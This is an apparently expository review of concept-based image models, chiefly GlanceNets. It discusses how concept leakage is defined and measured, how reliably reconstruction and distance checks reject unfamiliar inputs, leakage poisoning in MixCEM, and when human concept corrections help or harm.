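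The paper's abstract exists in two versions. In the one on the ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, Marconato and colleagues claim to prevent spurious information from "leaking into the learned concepts". In the one published by NeurIPS, they claim to prevent spurious concepts from "unintentionally affecting" the model's predictions. The experiments contradict the first claim but support the second for most unfamiliar inputs.

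The 2023 paper defines leakage by comparing the best possible predictor that has access to the concepts with the best one that doesn't. The rejection step doesn't change the concepts, so by this definition a GlanceNet leaks the same amount with or without that step.

The tests also can't show that alignment reduces leakage. Without rejection, the GlanceNet leaked slightly more than the concept bottleneck model on digits and considerably more on dSprites. Marconato and colleagues accept that alignment and disentanglement alone are not enough, but they didn't give the bottleneck model a rejection step, such as a distance check around the average encoding of each class or a separate autoencoder to measure reconstruction error. If the bottleneck model had rejected 85% of the digits and leaked at its usual rate on the rest, its leakage score would have fallen from 28% to about 4%. The GlanceNet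 does have a practical advantage, since its decoder and prototypes provide both checks without an extra network.

Even a model that refused 85% of all inputs at random would score about 4.5% on the digits. The rejection step is useful because it refuses most unfamiliar digits while accepting at least 90% of the training images. We therefore can't interpret a low leakage score without also knowing how many familiar inputs the model accepts.

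If a GlanceNet refuses to make a prediction for an 8, the user can't be misled by an explanation that treats it as a 5. But refusal doesn't change the encoder's concepts, so anyone who reuses the encoder for another task, or loosens the thresholds to get more answers, is still working with leaky concepts.

### How reliable the checks are

Refusing familiar images and accepting unfamiliar ones are both mistakes that matter in use. Suppose a GlanceNet receives 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and it accepts 90% of the familiar images and refuses 85% of the unfamiliar ones. It then refuses 90 familiar images and 85 unfamiliar ones, so just over half of its refusals are mistakes. It also accepts 15 unfamiliar images and explains each prediction with concepts that don't apply. With looser thresholds, it would refuse fewer familiar images but accept more unfamiliar ones.

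The 85% comes from simple images of digits, and the figure may be lower for photographs. Sun and colleagues trained their original method on six classes and tested it with images from four others added. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model puts every image in the right class or correctly calls it unknown. Their method scored 0.837 on MNIST and 0.655 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. An ordinary classifier scored 0.768 and 0.600.

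Sun and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, on photographs from 100 classes. Reconstruction error on its own gave the worst results of all the variants, and adding it to the check on encodings helped only a little. The check on encodings made no visible difference in a plain VAE and helped only after they added a "ladder" of connections that lets the encoder and decoder exchange information at several levels. GlanceNets lack these connections, and their success on dSprites depended almost entirely on reconstruction error.

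The checks may still work on photographs, since GlanceNets also learn from concept annotations, which the earlier method didn't use. But Marconato and colleagues didn't test for leakage on CelebA. Reconstruction error may well be a weak signal there, because a decoder that rebuilds a face from a few numbers will reconstruct many familiar faces poorly too. The threshold would have to be high enough to accept 95% of familiar faces.

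Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) give an example in which the training data are pairs of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). An autoencoder can compress each pair to one number and restore it perfectly. But it can also restore (1000, 1000) perfectly, even though that pair is far from all the training data. A GlanceNet's distance check would catch this case, because the encoding would be far from every prototype.

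The same thing can happen with images. Bouman and Heskes trained an ordinary autoencoder, not a VAE, on the digits 4, 5 and 7. By searching its latent space, they found an image that resembled none of the three but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. The unfamiliar image's encoding lay outside the region occupied by the training digits, so a distance check might have rejected it. But they warn that checking distance in the latent space doesn't always work either, because an unfamiliar image can have an encoding close to those of normal ones.

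Such deliberately constructed images are weak evidence of how often ordinary unfamiliar inputs would get through. More worryingly, the failures were unpredictable. They depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that, without unfamiliar examples, nobody can accurately judge whether a particular network will fail. They recommend at least searching for constructed images that get through a trained network before relying on it.

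Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, use the same three digits to explain why reducing one of the two kinds of mistake can increase the other. A network with plenty of capacity can learn to reproduce a wider range of images than it was trained on. An 8 still falls outside that range and gets a large error, but a 1 can fall inside it and be accepted. A network with too little capacity keeps mainly what the familiar digits have in common and loses what distinguishes them, so it reproduces familiar images poorly and rejects them. This suggests that opaque variables, which seemed to improve GlanceNets' alignment on CelebA, could also help the decoder reproduce unfamiliar faces and so make those faces harder to reject.

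Yamaç and colleagues propose a training method that needs no unfamiliar examples. They distort a familiar image and train the network so that its output is close to the clean original and far from the distorted version. The required distance from the distorted version increases with the size of the distortion. The method improved detection on standard benchmarks, although its mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of distortion used in training.

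This training may not suit GlanceNets, however. The theory predicts that it also moves the encodings of unfamiliar images towards those of familiar ones, and the measurements agreed with the predicted changes. In a GlanceNet, the training could therefore make the reconstruction check more reliable but the distance check less so.

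## Leakage on familiar inputs and how other concept models handle it

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "tail" and "fur". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the true values of these concepts should not help the model do better than guessing. In practice it can do much better, even on familiar photographs, which a GlanceNet's rejection step is meant to accept.

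The example comes from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), who, like Mahinpei and colleagues, attribute leakage to the use of continuous values for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues argued in 2023 that the cause is instead a lack of alignment. An aligned "fur" concept depends only on fur, so it can't vary with ear shape or anything else that distinguishes the two animals.

These explanations are compatible. Continuous values have the capacity to carry extra information, and a misaligned network uses it. Rounding every value to yes or no removes most of this capacity but not all of it, since mistakes can carry information too. For example, if a network misses the tail more often on cats than on dogs, a "no" for tail is evidence of a cat.

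### What alignment rules out

The 2023 paper proves that perfectly aligned concepts cannot leak. The theorem applies to labels that depend only on factors the concepts are not meant to encode. If the concepts contain no information about those factors, the best predictor that uses the concepts does no better than the best one that ignores them.

Like the 2022 definition, the theorem assumes that the factors don't affect one another. The proof deals with any remaining correlation by supposing that someone sets the outside factors independently of the rest. Real test sets aren't collected this way, so their factors can still be correlated. If most dogs in a collection have long fur and most cats have short fur, a perfectly aligned "fur length" concept will help to predict the label because true fur length does. Judging leakage by accuracy alone would wrongly count this as a leak.

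Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that zero leakage requires concepts free of outside information. This doesn't follow. Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, a rule that processing can destroy information but never create it. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. Since the label depends on the image only through the outside factors, the rule gives

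I(concepts; label) ≤ I(concepts; outside factors)

but the paper has the inequality the other way round. Suppose the "fur" concept also encodes how bright the background is, and brightness has nothing to do with species. The concept then contains outside information, yet its leakage on the cat-or-dog task is zero. It would leak on a different task, such as telling day from night. A low leakage score is therefore evidence only about the label that was tested.

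The proof that alignment prevents leakage doesn't use the faulty step, so the main result still holds. But it applies only to perfect alignment and doesn't show how much a nearly aligned concept can leak.

### Measuring leakage against the true concept

Most useful concepts do reveal something about the label, so a measure of leakage has to separate this legitimate information from the excess. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the two comparisons now in use:

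- **Task leakage:** the predicted concept reveals more about the label than the true concept does, or I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label).
- **Inter-concept leakage:** the predicted concept reveals more about some other concept than its own true value does.

For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, all with tails, and a network might miss the tail on 30% of the cats and 10% of the dogs. The true concept carries no information about the species, but the predicted concept carries about 0.047 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify every animal's species. All of that information is leakage, even though the network outputs only yes or no.

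For continuous activations, researchers can only estimate these quantities. The comparison can also miss a leak, because errors in a concept remove some of the legitimate information about the label, and the two sides come out equal if leaked information makes up the loss. The GlanceNets leakage percentages are based on accuracy, so they can't be converted into bits.

### Correcting a concept by hand

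Leakage matters partly because it can interfere with concept interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with its correct value and the model recomputes the label. In the earlier example of the brown horse on dry grass, the zebra model gave stripes 0.9 and mane 0.2 and chose "zebra". Someone who sees that the animal has no stripes can set that concept to 0. The zebra score then falls from 2.0 to 0.2, the horse score rises from −0.5 to 0.4, and the model switches to "horse" with a probability of 0.55. Setting the mane to 1 as well raises that probability to 0.73.

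A correction can also supply knowledge that is hard to convey in an image. For example, a radiologist who already knows that a patient has bone spurs can enter that fact before the model gives its answer.

The main GlanceNets experiments did not include corrections. In principle a GlanceNet can accept them, since its classifier is the same kind of weighted sum. But yes-or-no annotations don't specify how strong an activation should be, so someone would have to decide which value counts as a "yes".

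### Leakage poisoning and MixCEM

Many newer models are designed to allow leakage, to make up for concepts that nobody annotated. A concept embedding model, for instance, represents each concept with a list of numbers computed from the image, rather than with a single activation. The list can hold details beyond the concept, and some of them remain after a person corrects the concept. If the person marks "stripes" as present, the model switches to its "stripes present" list for that image, which still contains those details.

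Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that this backfires on unfamiliar inputs. When they added noise to the test images, the extra details became misleading, and concept embedding models remained much less accurate than on clean images even after every concept was corrected. They call this leakage poisoning. A standard concept bottleneck model avoids it once all the concepts are corrected, because nothing computed from the noisy image then reaches the classifier.

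Their alternative, MixCEM, has two parts for each concept. One is a pair of global lists, for "present" and "absent", that are the same for every image. The other is a pair of residual lists computed from the image, which carry the leaked information. The model combines them according to how certain it is about the concept:

list used = global list + (1 − H(p)) × residual list

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is its entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split. With p at 0.99 the residual keeps 92% of its strength, with p at 0.7 it keeps 12%, and at 0.5 it disappears. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so this scaling is meant to reduce leakage where it would do harm. During training the researchers also drop residuals at random and penalise errors the model makes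 when given only the global lists and the true concepts.

On clean photographs of birds from 200 species, this costs almost nothing in accuracy:

| Model | All 112 concepts | A quarter of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 71.0% | 56.5% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% |

On noisy images, MixCEM gained far more from corrections than the other leaky models. Its largest improvement over a concept embedding model was about 48%, on animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also ask that a corrected model do at least as well as a classifier that uses only the corrected concepts and ignores the image. MixCEM usually did, with exceptions on two of the six tasks.

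They left GlanceNets out of the comparison because a GlanceNet has no procedure for accepting corrections to an input it has rejected. This is accurate for the published model, but the limitation seems easy to remove. A person could fill in the concepts of a rejected image and pass them to the classifier. If they filled in every concept, the image would no longer affect the label.

Refusing may also be better when no person is there to help. When noise corrupted 5% of the pixels in the bird images, MixCEM's accuracy with a quarter of the concepts fell from 74.5% to 29.7%. That was higher than the concept embedding model's 24.1%, but most of the answers were wrong. MixCEM's advantage depends on someone who can still recognise the concepts in the image. Its safeguard also assumes the model is uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. A network that confidently rules out "is a 4" for an unfamiliar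 digit would let nearly all of the residual through.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He names GlanceNets among the works that treat leakage as inherently undesirable. His main argument is about incomplete concept sets, which lack something needed to predict the label. Without "scales", for example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles from its concepts. He considers incomplete sets the normal case, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance. A model that uses only the true content of the concepts in an incomplete set must be inaccurate, however well it is trained.

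He tests this on the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. The strict model's classifier learns from the true concept values alone. The leaky model is a hybrid that passes its classifier the concepts plus 500 free activations with no assigned meaning. Its training adds a term for the label error that remains when all 22 concepts are set to their true values.

The hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for the strict model. They predicted concepts about equally well, scoring 93.7% and 93.9% on a measure of how reliably a model ranks images with a concept above images without it. The hybrid also gained more from corrections. To check whether the two models used the concepts similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared their five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two strict models trained from different random starts. Without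 the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

The accuracy gap is real, but its size partly reflects the set-up. The full set of 112 bird concepts is complete by construction, and random deletion made it incomplete. Experts limited to 22 concepts would presumably pick informative ones. It's hard to know how large the gap is elsewhere. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models use this bird collection, and they note that it is unclear whether the concepts in existing data sets are complete. They built synthetic tasks with a known rule from concepts to label, so that researchers can remove a relevant concept and measure the effect.

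The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Matching the five largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 free activations contribute together, and they must contribute a lot to account for most of a 26-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This is true if the aim is to explain why a bird belongs to a species. But the strict model's concepts fully determine its output, right or wrong, and a user can trace the whole calculation rather than only part of it, as with the hybrid.

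Espinosa Zarlenga reports that critics of leakage such as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that accurate concept predictions don't by themselves make a bottleneck, and that a user who inspects them can't reconstruct the model's reasoning if other information also gets through. Leaked information can also give a model access to shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its usual background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate and doesn't try to refute it, on the grounds that shortcuts affect all neural networks. That concession matters a great deal to anyone who chose a concept-based model to catch shortcuts.

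Part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the hybrid's free activations as leakage because they carry information that bypasses the concepts. The 2023 definition concerns information inside the concepts, so under it a hybrid could have perfectly aligned, leak-free concepts alongside its free activations.

### When corrections make things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two conditions to distinguish acceptable leakage, which he calls benign, from harmful leakage. They use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), which is the information A provides about B when C is already known.

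- **Sufficiency:** the leaked part supplies everything in the image that matters for the label and that the true concepts lack. In symbols, I(label; leaked part | true concepts) ≈ I(label; image | true concepts).
- **Localisation:** the information that a concept contributes to the label sits in the component that a correction changes, and isn't spread through the rest.

He proves that minimising his extra training term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency if corrections are localised and the classifier is flexible enough. He does not prove a comparable result for localisation, but suggests that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions.

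In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that these conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. In their construction, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired, but replacing a predicted concept with its true value can increase the error by any amount.

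In a made-up example, an animal is a reptile exactly when it has scales. The network gets "scales" wrong on 10 images out of 100, equally often for reptiles and other animals, and one free activation switches on for exactly those 10. The classifier has learned to reverse its answer whenever that activation is on, so all 100 labels are right. When a person corrects the 10 concept mistakes, the free activation stays on, so the classifier still reverses its answer and gets those 10 labels wrong. Both conditions hold here, because the true concept alone determines the label and the predicted concept combined with the free activation is just as informative.

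Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concepts alone can guarantee useful corrections, so the result is less of a reversal than it may seem. His training term would also penalise this model, whose errors appear when every concept is correct. But people seldom correct every concept, and the term does not directly limit the error after only some corrections.

Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on hybrids trained with 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, following 512 random orders of correction. When the hybrids were trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting every concept slightly reduced the average error from its level before any corrections. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above that level at some point. These increases were small, with the largest in each order averaging 0.0054. When the model was trained without the term, correcting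 every concept raised the error by an average of 0.0198.

They then added a second term that penalises any single correction that increases the error. This cut the average worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concept set left out more of what determines the label, which is also when leakage is most useful.

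### Where GlanceNets fit

A GlanceNet's opaque variables resemble the hybrid's free activations, but the classifier never receives them. Training can still cause leakage, however. If the concept set is incomplete, the model can raise label accuracy only by encoding the missing information in the concepts, and the label term in the training objective rewards this. The concept error discourages it, but doesn't fully prevent it when the annotations are yes-or-no. The GlanceNets alignment experiments couldn't reveal this conflict because their labels came from the annotated concepts.

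Of the models Espinosa Zarlenga tested, the most similar to a GlanceNet is a concept bottleneck model that learns concepts and labels together and gives its classifier the raw activations, as a GlanceNet does. With 22 bird concepts, corrections barely improved this model until he added his training term. A GlanceNet's decoder and class prototypes might change the outcome, but the same problem seems likely when the concept set is incomplete.

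The term would be simple to add to a GlanceNet because it needs only one more pass through the classifier. It might make corrections effective, but the information in the named concepts would still limit accuracy after a full correction. Passing the opaque variables to the classifier would remove that limit, but a user could then no longer explain the label from the named concepts alone.
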